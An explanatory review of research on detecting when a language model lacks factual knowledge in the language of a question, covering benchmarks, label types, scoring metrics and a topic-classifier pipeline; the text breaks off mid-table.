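# Detecting when a language model lacks knowledge in the language of a question, and how the detectors are tested

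## What it means to lack knowledge in a language, and how a detector is scored

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. It answers factual questions from what that training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Some languages make up far more of that writing than others. Tens of millions of people speak Yorùbá or Hausa, for instance, but the web has little text in either. A model may therefore answer a question correctly in English and wrongly in another language, or fail in both. A detector is a procedure that gives each question or answer a score or a yes/no verdict on whether the model lacks the knowledge it needs. With a reliable detector, a system could abstain (decline to answer when the answer is likely to be wrong), look the fact up, or try the question in another language.

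Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. They asked an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters for the capital of Irion County, Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Harbor Beach in Bengali and Albemarle in Hindi, and its Urdu answer was also wrong. A Bengali reader who sees only a place name can't tell that the model would have answered correctly in English.

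### Languages, topics and facts

A low-resource language is one with little text in the model's training data. Low-resource knowledge is a topic with little training text in a particular language, even if that language is high-resource. The term comes from *1+1>2* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example of a question in English about the details of Chinese history. English has more training text than any other language, but comparatively little of it covers that subject. A detector that checked only the language of the question would classify this one as safe. The Bengali question about Irion County involves both problems, since Bengali has little training text and presumably little of that text covers the counties of Texas.

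The query language is the language in which the model is asked a question. A fact is inaccessible if the model can give it in some other language but not in the query language, and missing if the model can't give it in any language. Mertzon is inaccessible in Bengali. Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023, an example from *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), may be missing. A model might give the figure in English but get it wrong in Yorùbá, or it might never have stored the figure, in which case it will be wrong in every language. *NaijaFacts* tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian official statistics, written in five languages. Average accuracy was 20% in English and 11% in Yorùbá, so the query language made some difference. But the same models scored about 50% in English on matching questions about the United States and the United Kingdom, and translating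 the Nigerian questions can't close that gap because both sets were already in English.

The distinction between inaccessible and missing knowledge matters because translating the question may help the model produce an inaccessible fact, whereas a missing fact has to come from outside the model. It is also hard to draw, because nobody tests a model in every language, so a test can only approximate missing knowledge. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on *INCLUDE-2.0*, a set of four-option exam questions in 91 languages. They call a question "knowledge-dark" when the models, taken together, do no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. Of the questions about fixed regional facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark, and among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. The test uses only two languages per question, so a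 fact might still be accessible in a third. It also pools the models, and one of them may well hold a fact that the others lack.

### Why a wrong answer does not prove that knowledge is missing

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, use the label HK− for a wrong answer from a model that does not hold the right one, and HK+ for a wrong answer from a model that does. HK+ errors turned up across all the models and datasets they examined. How common they can be is clearer from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who replaced the vague word "know" with two tests. They put each question *q* to the model eight times and took *g*(*q*), the share of right answers among those that a grader could call right or wrong. Then, for a fact *f*:

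- the model **encodes** *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one task *q* that shows the model the original passage up to the point where the answer would come;
- the model **knows** *f* if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every one of four questions about it, two in each direction (who played first at this club; where did this band first play).

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Yet they could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts, and they could not recall 11–12% even when they reasoned at length before answering. The test for knowing a fact is strict, since a model must answer all four questions about it correctly, and using facts from Wikipedia favors the models. Calderon and colleagues varied the phrasing and direction of their questions but not the language. Even so, their result shows that a wrong answer does not necessarily mean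 the model lacks the fact.

Repeated failure to produce a word does not prove that a model lacks knowledge of it either. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examined words that models had failed to produce in twenty-one sampled attempts. Models recovered more of these words when given one unit of the word's form as a cue than in a matched retry without the cue. The difference was 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese.

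A model may also misread a question because of the language it is written in. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on questions about content supplied in the prompt, and varied only the language of presentation. Scores differed by 0.078 on average, although missing facts alone should have caused little difference. Only about 0.016 remained after the study subtracted the difference between English and Portuguese, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the baseline.

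A model may also reach the answer but fail to express it in the language of the question. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced this in a small Llama model with the "logit lens", which converts the hidden state at each layer (the vector of numbers the model computes there for a token, a word or piece of a word) into the word the model would predict from it. The model answered 21.3% of the prompts correctly across six languages. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the answer in the query language never replaced it. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same two steps, solving and then translating, in a word-translation task. The translation step succeeded for French and Indonesian but failed for Marathi.

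In the other 78.3% of errors that Lu and colleagues examined, the English answer never appeared. Many of these errors were not caused by missing facts. Adding two correction vectors to the hidden states, one to strengthen recall and one to strengthen translation, raised accuracy by 19 points on average across the languages, even though the vectors contained no facts. This fits the mechanistic work that *PolyFact* (2026) reviews, which traces gaps between languages to the model failing either to map the prompt into representations that its languages share or to turn the result into words of the right language.

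Afolabi and colleagues found almost no sign that models know the answer but fail to express it in the language of the question. When they kept the question in the Nigerian language but asked for the answer in English, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.9 points. They conclude that a model which fails on such a question in Yorùbá does not know the fact. That goes a little too far, because the model could still have failed to understand the Yorùbá or to recall the fact from a Yorùbá prompt. The result probably differs from the Llama result because the questions covered different kinds of facts. Lu and colleagues asked about facts such as national religions and currencies, which a model is far more likely to know in English than the tables of a Nigerian health survey.

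A model may also have learned something false. TruthfulQA, an English test, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, which a model can learn from the same texts that people read. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) extended the test to Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Twelve open models did best in English and worst in Basque, though the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. The scores do not distinguish learned falsehoods from guesses. This distinction matters for detection because a model may show every outward sign of confidence when it repeats a learned falsehood. A similar problem occurs when the right answer depends on the country, as with speed limits or the voting age, and the model gives an American or European answer by default.

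### Four kinds of label

To test a detector, researchers need a label, a recorded verdict that they treat as true, for each question. The published tests use four kinds of label.

A topic label is a judgement of which language community a question belongs to. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 classify each question twice as Chinese-specific, English-specific or common-sense, and people checked the questions where the two passes disagreed. The labelling did not involve the models under test.

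A coverage label is a count or estimate of how much text about a fact exists in a language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the training documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, such as France and Paris. It takes less work to check which languages have a Wikipedia article on the entity. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ECLeKTic test, which uses facts about entities that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the test's languages.

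A correctness label records whether the tested model's answer was right. For short answers, Datta and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer, though this rule mislabels some responses.

An answerability label records whether a question has an answer. The unanswerable questions in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) include questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", and questions about entities that do not exist.

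The question about Irion County, asked in Bengali, shows how much these can differ. Suppose the training data contained several Bengali articles naming Mertzon as the county's capital.

| Label | Basis | Verdict on the Bengali question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | It concerns a county in Texas | Lacks knowledge |
| Coverage | Several Bengali articles state the fact | Has knowledge |
| Correctness | The model answered Harbor Beach | Lacks knowledge |
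| Answerability | The county exists and has a capital | Has knowledge |

Asking the question in English reverses the topic and correctness verdicts but not the answerability verdict. Replacing the Llama model with a better one trained on the same data can change only the correctness verdict.

Such disagreements occur in real data, in both directions. Liu and colleagues found facts that the model recalled in a language even though they were rare in that language's training text, mostly because the English version was frequent. Diskind and colleagues used facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, and models still missed many of them. Letting the model choose which language to reason in raised accuracy on these by 16 points, compared with 7 points for reasoning in the query language. A good score against one kind of label is therefore weak evidence of a good score against another.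 The answerability label is the least relevant here, because a detector might separate invented towns from real ones perfectly and still give no indication of whether the model can name the capital of a real county.

Detectors also differ in the signal they use. One possible signal is the question's topic, which assumes that a model is weak on subjects foreign to the query language. Training counts measure how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. Confidence is either the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer or a figure it generates when prompted to rate its certainty. Consistency is how much the model's answers agree when it is given the same question several times. Hidden states are the numbers inside the model, which researchers use to train a probe, a small classifier that separates right answers from wrong ones or real questions from impossible ones.

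### Scoring a detector

Take 100 questions in some language, of which the model answers 20 correctly, and let a wrong answer count as lack of knowledge. Suppose a detector flags 70 of the questions with the verdict "lacks knowledge". Its confusion table, which sets verdicts against labels, might look like this:

| | Model was wrong | Model was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: "lacks knowledge" | 64 | 6 | 70 |
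| Detector: "has knowledge" | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged questions that the model answered wrongly, here 64 of 70, or 91%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flagged, 64 of 80, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The detector correctly flagged 64 wrong answers and correctly left 14 right answers unflagged, so its accuracy is 78 of 100, or 78%.

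A detector that labels every question "lacks knowledge" without looking at it is right about the 80 wrong answers and wrong about the 20 right ones. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, two points higher than the first detector's. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is also higher, at 89% compared with 85%. But the first detector is more useful to the user, because 14 of the 30 answers it lets through are right, which is 47% compared with 20% for the model alone, while the second detector lets no answers through.

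Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the base rate, the share of questions that carry a given label, which varies by language in multilingual tests. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports that Qwen3 8B, a small open model, answered 26% of one question set correctly in English and 12% in Japanese. A detector that always gave the verdict "lacks knowledge" would therefore be 74% accurate in English and 88% accurate in Japanese, which a careless reader could mistake for better detection in Japanese. Any of these scores means little without the score that a constant verdict would get on the same questions.

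AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that always outputs "lacks knowledge" gives every answer the same score. All 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the example of 100 questions are then ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The detector in the confusion table has an AUROC of 0.75. Datta and colleagues chose AUROC because right and wrong answers were often far from balanced in their data.

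AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten doesn't change it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of right answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector gives 10 of the 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 6 of these are right. It gives the other 90 a confidence of 0.2, and 14 are right. The gaps are 0.30 and about 0.044, so the ECE is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.044, or 0.07.

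The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome for each answer, averaged over all answers. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

| Confidence given to the 100 answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
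| 0 for every answer (always "lacks knowledge") | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for ten answers, 0.2 for ninety | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The detector in the middle row repeats the model's average accuracy for every question, so it has a perfect ECE but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is only slightly worse than that of the detector in the last row. Kyriakou and colleagues found the same problem in practice. A baseline that used only the share of right answers in the training data had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.50, averaged over their six languages. Their trained probe, tested in French, had a worse ECE of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.82.

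## Asking the same question in two languages

A simple way to distinguish inaccessible knowledge from missing knowledge is to ask each question twice, once in the query language and once in English. A right answer only in English suggests that the model has the fact but cannot access it in the query language, while two wrong answers suggest that it lacks the fact. Romanou and colleagues built INCLUDE-2.0 to make this comparison on a large scale. They collected over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from school and university exams, professional certificates and licensing tests, then used GPT-5.5 to translate every question and its options into English.

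### Four types of knowledge and four outcomes

Each question belongs to one of four types:

- **Region-agnostic**: the answer is the same everywhere, as with a law of physics.
- **Region-conditional**: the answer changes from country to country, as with the voting age.
- **Region-anchored**: the question concerns a particular place, and widely available sources document the answer, as with a capital city or a major treaty.
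- **Region-embedded**: the question concerns a particular place, and mostly local sources carry the answer, as with a folk instrument or a minor historical figure.

GPT-5.5 assigned the types. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 questions and agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 matched their shared label on about 90% of those 76. The distinction between anchored and embedded facts depends on a judgement about whether major English reference works document the fact. Nobody searched those works, so the type is at best a rough label of coverage.

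A model can answer a question correctly in both languages, in the original only, in English only, or in neither. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome for five models, calculated from the accuracies that Romanou and colleagues report. It excludes region-agnostic questions. The last row shows the percentages expected from guessing separately in each language.

| Model | Both | Original only | English only | Neither |
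|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 41.4 | 12.2 | 15.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 18.0 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 46.2 |
| Pure guessing | 6.25 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |

Every model did worse on embedded facts than on anchored ones. With questions in the original language, accuracy was lower by an average of 14.5 points for the four frontier models and 14.4 for the open-weight models. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 86.1% on anchored facts and 72.5% on embedded ones. Weak command of the local language can't be the main cause, because GPT-5.5 had an even larger gap on the English translations, 82.5% against 63.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the two types of question come from different exams and weren't matched for difficulty.

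Which language worked better depended on the model. With region-agnostic questions excluded, all four frontier models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11 points. *CulturALL* (2026) reports a similar advantage for the original language on culturally grounded questions in 14 languages, where the score on English translations was 36.4%, about 8% below the score on the originals.

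Part of the frontier models' advantage in the original language probably arises because translation damages some questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original language and 75.5% in English on region-agnostic questions, whose answers don't depend on local knowledge. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may stop making sense when translated into English. If a model answers such a question correctly only in the original language, it may not have any knowledge that is unavailable to it in English.

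### Two wrong answers and missing knowledge

Guessing makes it harder to infer from wrong answers in both languages that the model lacks the knowledge. A model that knows nothing and guesses independently among four options in each language is wrong in both 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), right in exactly one 37.5% of the time, and right in both 6% of the time.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in two languages, and it knows the answers to 60 in both languages and 40 in neither. It will get about 22 or 23 of those 40 wrong in both languages. Another 15 will look like knowledge that it has but can't access in one of the languages, and two or three will look like knowledge that it has in both. If the model answers the 60 it knows correctly in both languages, then using "wrong in both" to detect missing knowledge has perfect precision but only 56% recall.

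The same arithmetic can correct the observed figures. Let *n* be the share of questions whose answer the model knows in neither language, and *e* the share it knows only in English. If the model is always right when it knows the answer and guesses independently when it doesn't, then:

- share wrong in both = 9*n*/16
- share right in English only = 3*n*/16 + 3*e*/4

Tiny Aya Global, a model with about 3 billion parameters, answered 46.2% of questions wrong in both languages, which gives an *n* of 82%. Guessing alone should then make it right only in the original language on 15.4% of questions, and the actual figure was 15.2%. So practically all of the knowledge it seems able to access only in the original language could be luck.

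The correction doesn't work for GPT-5.5. The model got 18.8% of questions wrong in both languages, which gives an *n* of 33%. Guessing alone should then make it right only in English on 6.3% of questions, but the actual figure was 4.4%, which would make *e* negative. GPT-5.5 evidently doesn't guess independently in each language, and tends to repeat its choice. If it guessed at random but always picked the same option in both versions, it would get 75% of unknown questions wrong twice, and *n* would be 25%. If it held a false belief about every unknown fact, it would get all of them wrong twice, and *n* would be 18.8%. The share of questions it can't answer in either language is therefore between 19% and 33%, depending on how it picks wrong answers.

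Asking each version of the question several times would help separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Suppose the model is asked each version three times with the options shuffled, and counts as knowing the answer only if it is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses afresh each time passes in a given language once in 64 tries on average. However, a model with real but shaky knowledge will also fail more often.

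Pooling results from many models, as Romanou and colleagues do for their "knowledge-dark" questions, also reduces the effect of luck. But that label covers both scores at chance and scores below it. In Nigeria, 30.0% of the anchored and embedded questions were knowledge-dark. The models scored about at chance on 14.1%, as they would if they didn't know the answers, and significantly below chance on 15.9%. Guessing rarely produces such low scores across so many models. They must have favored the same wrong option, perhaps because they share a misconception, because one of the false options is especially tempting, or because the answer key is wrong. In Qatar, 37.5% of the questions were knowledge-dark and 32.8% were below chance, though there were only 259 questions. It seems wrong to count the below-chance questions as facts that no model has learned without first looking at what the models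 answered.

A single wrong answer can also be noise. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers in a second language are centered on a different answer or merely more scattered around the same one. Their example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, which a Hindi document gives as 1992. If a model can't retrieve the fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew guesses should be arbitrary years, but if it is only less confident, they should cluster around 1992.

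Researchers sampled ten answers per question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the averages across languages. For about 90% of questions in ECLeKTic, a test based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, the averaged answers in the two languages were as close to each other as correct answers are. On a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within each question, the figure was about 95%.

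This suggests that many "English only" and "original only" outcomes would disappear with repeated sampling. It doesn't show that the model knew the facts, because a model that is wrong in the same way in both languages also has matching averages. Turning off the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave founding years for Kreeda Bharti that averaged 1991.7 at its default temperature, but it answered 1986 every time at temperature zero. Many tests ask only once at temperature zero, and they would record an error here about a fact that the model roughly knows.

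### Subtracting language proficiency

A model may recall more about Greek customs when asked in Greek and still score higher in English because it is more proficient in English. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in 79 models and 13 languages. They measured proficiency with culture-agnostic questions and cultural knowledge with local exam questions screened by native speakers. Both sets came in the local language and in English.

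Raw accuracies on the two sets aren't comparable, because one set may be harder. So Zhang and colleagues fitted an item response model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives every question *i* a difficulty *b* and every model an ability *θ* for each combination of question set and language:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

The difficulty of a question is assumed to stay the same in translation. Three differences then follow:

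- GlobalGap = *θ* in the local language − *θ* in English, on culture-agnostic questions
- LocalGap = *θ* in the local language − *θ* in English, on culture-specific questions
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

In Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, GlobalGap averaged −1.22. A gap of that size lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 70% in English to 41% in the local language. LocalGap was only −0.27, which lowers the chance from 70% to 64%. KnowledgeGap, which is LocalGap minus GlobalGap, was therefore +0.95, meaning that using the local language reduced the models' performance much less on cultural questions than on general ones.

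KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language and didn't clearly depend on how much text a language has. GlobalGap was never positive, and it clearly depended on the amount of text. Models from a language's home region had a larger KnowledgeGap in that language. For example, the KnowledgeGap in Chinese was +1.44 for Chinese models and +0.74 for the others.

The way the questions were translated probably inflates these numbers. The culture-agnostic questions were written in English and translated into the local languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. Any drop in performance caused by translation therefore lowers GlobalGap and raises LocalGap, and both changes increase KnowledgeGap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should limit the effect on LocalGap.

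The other problem is again guessing. In the item response model, a weak enough language model scores zero, but on questions with four options it would score 25% by guessing. Suppose a model knows 60% of the general questions in English and 40% in the local language, and 30% and 16% of the cultural ones. These two drops are equal on the log-odds scale, so the true KnowledgeGap is zero. Lucky guesses raise the scores to 70% and 55% on the general questions, and to 47.5% and 37% on the cultural ones. KnowledgeGap is then about +0.21, which is well short of the averages of 0.68 to 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues found for their four groups of languages, but isn't negligible.

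INCLUDE-2.0 offers a check, because all of its questions originated in the local language. If we apply the same subtraction to its raw accuracies, with region-agnostic questions as the baseline and embedded ones as the cultural set, the local language has an advantage of 5 to 13 points in all 23 models for which Romanou and colleagues list these scores. The small models score close to chance on embedded facts, so much of their advantage may come from the same guessing effect. The frontier models score well above chance and still show an advantage of 5 to 8 points. The main remaining doubt about that advantage is that a folk term may lose more meaning in translation than a physics problem does.

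Romanou and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and computed the share it got wrong in the original language. For region-specific questions (conditional, anchored and embedded together), this share ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 57.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share for region-agnostic questions was nearly as high in most models, and the difference was never more than 5.8 percentage points. General difficulty with the language therefore accounts for most of these failures. This result only seems to disagree with the previous comparison, because the measure leaves out questions that a model gets right only in the original language, where an advantage for the local language would show up.

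Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak scores in a local language often reflect poor proficiency, not missing cultural knowledge. Their figures support a narrower claim, because KnowledgeGap compares access to knowledge through one language with access through another. A model could have a large positive value and still lack most of the culture's facts in both languages. KnowledgeGap is also an average over hundreds of questions, or as few as 73 in Japanese, so it can indicate that Greek is a good language for asking a particular model about Greece, but not which questions the model will get wrong.

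### Questions without options

Open questions leave little room for lucky guesses. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote KoLasSimpleQA, a test of 2,147 short-answer questions in nine languages. They counted a topic as language-specific if its Wikipedia article existed in only one language, and as general if the article existed in very many.

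Averaged over the nine languages, GPT-4o scored 90.2 on general questions and 37.6 on language-specific ones, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.7 and 14.8. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Translating the questions into English first improved most models' scores on general topics in most languages, but on language-specific topics, models generally did better with the original question.

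This is roughly what one would expect if models often fail on general topics because they can't access knowledge they have, and on language-specific topics because they lack the knowledge. Translation helps a model retrieve a fact that it learned in English, but it can't supply a fact that hardly any English text contains. A model's stated confidence was little use for telling these two kinds of failure apart. On language-specific questions, the average calibration error (ECE) was 0.50 in the original language and 0.48 after translation, compared with 0.13 and 0.06 on general ones. Since the models got most of the language-specific questions wrong, errors that large must be mainly overconfidence.

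For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about locally relevant topics from popular Wikipedia pages. Human translators translated the questions into English, so translation errors affect the comparison less. The "mother tongue effect" is a model's accuracy in the original language minus its accuracy on the same questions in English. It was about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, and 3 for GPT-4o, while the weaker Mixtral chat model did 5 points better in English.

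Models often answer a question correctly in only one of the two languages, which these averages don't show. Of the MultiLoKo questions that a model answered correctly in at least one language, even the best models answered only 46% correctly in both. GPT-5.5's figure on the region-specific part of INCLUDE-2.0 is 80%, but it is a much newer model and the questions were multiple-choice. The MultiLoKo figure is also lower because correct answers counted as wrong unless they matched a reference answer word for word.

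This kind of scoring can mislead when a model doesn't follow the required answer format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't follow it in English, and scored 4.8% even on questions written in English. As a result, it appeared to have a mother tongue effect of 24 points, which would suggest that it had a great deal of knowledge it couldn't use in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their comparisons between languages.

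They also tested Google Translate in place of human translators. Average scores fell for every model, by 4 to 6 points for the three best. That is about as large as the mother tongue effect, so researchers who use machine translation could easily mistake one for the other. GPT-5.5, the translator for INCLUDE-2.0, is likely better than Google Translate, but Romanou and colleagues didn't have people check all of its translations.

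When its questions were asked in English, Bengali rose from 26th to 4th in a ranking of languages from easiest to hardest by the models' average score. Urdu and Hindi also rose. The models seem to know a fair amount that they can't produce when asked in these languages. Russian, however, fell from 7th to 21st. Always retrying a failed question in English would therefore work much better for Bengali speakers than for Russian speakers.

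### Reaching an answer without producing it

Asking a question in two languages can show that a model can answer it in English but not in Marathi, but it doesn't show where the Marathi attempt went wrong. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* examines two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, as they translate single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs. The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer. When the final output was wrong, they attributed the failure to translation if an earlier layer had the right concept in any language other than the source.

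By this count, translation accounted for half of all failures in Aya 23 and 59% in Llama 3.1. For Llama's Spanish-to-Marathi translations, the share was 91%. When Aya 23 started from Telugu, which it wasn't trained to support, it seldom found the right concept at any layer, and translation accounted for only 17.5% of its failures. A model can thus fail because it doesn't understand the query language or because it can't write in it.

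The counting rule is generous, because one correct word at any layer in any of dozens of languages is enough to credit the model with having solved the task. Translating a word is also a special case, because the prompt supplies the concept and the model only has to rename it. When Lu and colleagues traced factual questions, the English answer appeared internally in only about a fifth of the errors. In those cases, the model does seem to have knowledge it can't access. When the English answer had appeared, the model produced the right word in the query language 40% of the time. Adding a vector that pushed its hidden states toward those of an explicit translation task raised this to 68%.

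INCLUDE-2.0 can't detect this kind of failure because the model only has to give the letter of an option. A model may be able to pick the right name from four in Marathi but not write it, so it could pass the test in both languages and still give a Marathi speaker a wrong answer to an open question.

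## A classifier that judges the topic of the question

Comparing a model's answers in two languages identifies inaccessible knowledge only if the right answers are known, and a system that serves users doesn't have them. In 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced a detector that doesn't need them. It reads only the question and judges whether the topic is poorly covered in the language of the question. They tested it with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and four other models. All six have since been replaced, so the design and the method of testing matter more today than the scores.

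### From the question to an answer in another language

Each query language has its own detector, a classifier trained from BERT. BERT is an older and much smaller language model that researchers often adapt to sort text into categories. The English detector should flag questions specific to Chinese, and the Chinese detector should flag questions specific to English. Neither should flag common-sense questions, which here means ones that don't depend on any one language or culture.

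Take the English question "What are some famous dishes from Guangdong?" The pipeline has four steps:

1. The English detector reads the question. If it doesn't flag it, the model answers as usual.
2. If it does, a prompt informs the model that the question's background is uncommon in English and asks which language would suit it best.
3. The system translates the question into that language, presumably Chinese, and the model answers it.
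4. The system translates the answer back into English. It then either substitutes this for the model's direct answer or has the model merge the two.

The detector exists partly to save time. When 5% of the questions were low-resource, it cut the average time per question from over 9 seconds to under 6.5, because most questions skipped steps 2 to 4.

### How the questions got their labels

The training data combined eight existing question sets with a ninth, MULTIGEN, which GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. GPT-4 labelled the questions twice at a high temperature, so that any uncertainty would show up as disagreement between the labels. People then checked the disagreements and also removed questions that were too hard or ambiguous.

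| Source | Chinese-specific | Common-sense | English-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 1,200 | 2,162 | 2,751 | 6,113 |
| KgCLUE (Chinese) | 1,218 | 610 | 172 | 2,000 |
| MULTIGEN (written by GPT-4) | 1,095 | 1,121 | 1,083 | 3,299 |
| Six English sets | 203 | 3,564 | 4,247 | 8,014 |
| All | 3,716 | 7,457 | 8,253 | 19,426 |

This procedure missed any mistake that GPT-4 made twice. The CMMLU row looks suspicious, because 45% of the questions in a Chinese exam collection were labeled English-specific. The prompt for MULTIGEN suggests a reason. Its example of "English knowledge" is a question about the psychologist Piaget, who was Swiss and wrote in French. The English-specific label seems to cover Western academic subjects in general, many of which Chinese textbooks cover well. Removing the ambiguous questions also made the remaining ones easier to classify than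 the questions users actually ask.

### Accuracy and base rates

The English detector was 94.98% accurate and the Chinese one 86.64%. A single multilingual BERT did almost as well in both languages. The table compares these figures with the accuracy of two simpler rules, assuming the test questions had the same mix of labels and sources as the whole dataset.

| | English detector | Chinese detector |
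|---|---|---|
| Share of questions labelled low-resource | 19.1% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy of always saying "not low-resource" | 80.9% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy of going by the source alone | 83.1% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy of the detector | 95.0% | 86.6% |

Most of the English detector's large lead over the Chinese detector comes from the base rate. Compared with always giving the same verdict, the English detector makes 74% fewer errors and the Chinese detector makes 69% fewer.

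The rule in the third row gives every question the more common verdict for its source. This is a useful comparison because classifiers often learn to recognize where a question came from. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers, which are meant to send easy queries to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Most sent nearly all the queries from a given test set to the same model, however hard each query was. The BERT detectors could have relied on the source in a similar way, since 95% of the Chinese-specific questions came from three of the nine sources. But using the source alone would have raised accuracy by only two points in English and six in Chinese, so the detectors must have learned something about the questions themselves.

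Huang and colleagues also report recall, which equals accuracy to the last digit in every row. This suggests that they averaged the recall of the two classes, weighting each by its share of the questions. Such an average always equals accuracy, so it adds no information. Recall on the low-resource questions alone would be useful, but they don't report it.

It can still be estimated, because weighted precision and F1 do depend on how the errors divide between missed questions and false alarms. With the base rates in the table, the published averages fit an English detector that catches about 83% of low-resource questions and wrongly flags about 2% of the others, and a Chinese detector that catches about 85% and wrongly flags about 12%.

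False alarms matter more in practice than in the test because Huang and colleagues expect low-resource questions to be a small part of what users ask. If these make up 50 of every 1,000 questions, the English detector will flag about 42 of them and about 21 of the other 950, so two-thirds of its flags will be correct. The Chinese detector will flag about 43 of them and roughly 115 of the others, so only 27% of its flags will be correct.

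### One verdict for six models

Nobody tested a model to produce the labels, so the same detector can be used with every model, which saves the work of building one for each. But its output for a question is the same whether or not the model in use can answer it.

Huang and colleagues ran the full pipeline with six models on five test sets, each in an English and a Chinese version. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points across the 60 combinations. The largest gains came from English test sets translated into Chinese. On HalluEval, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 47.99% to 64.36% in Chinese, compared with 67.13% in English. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 82.7% on the Chinese version of TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions. The pipeline made little difference when the questions were in the test set's original language.

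There were also losses, and they follow a pattern. The next table gives accuracy on roughly 230 questions about China, all of which should count as low-resource in English.

| Model | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English | Asked in English, with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34b | 63.6% | 33.3% | 55.8% |
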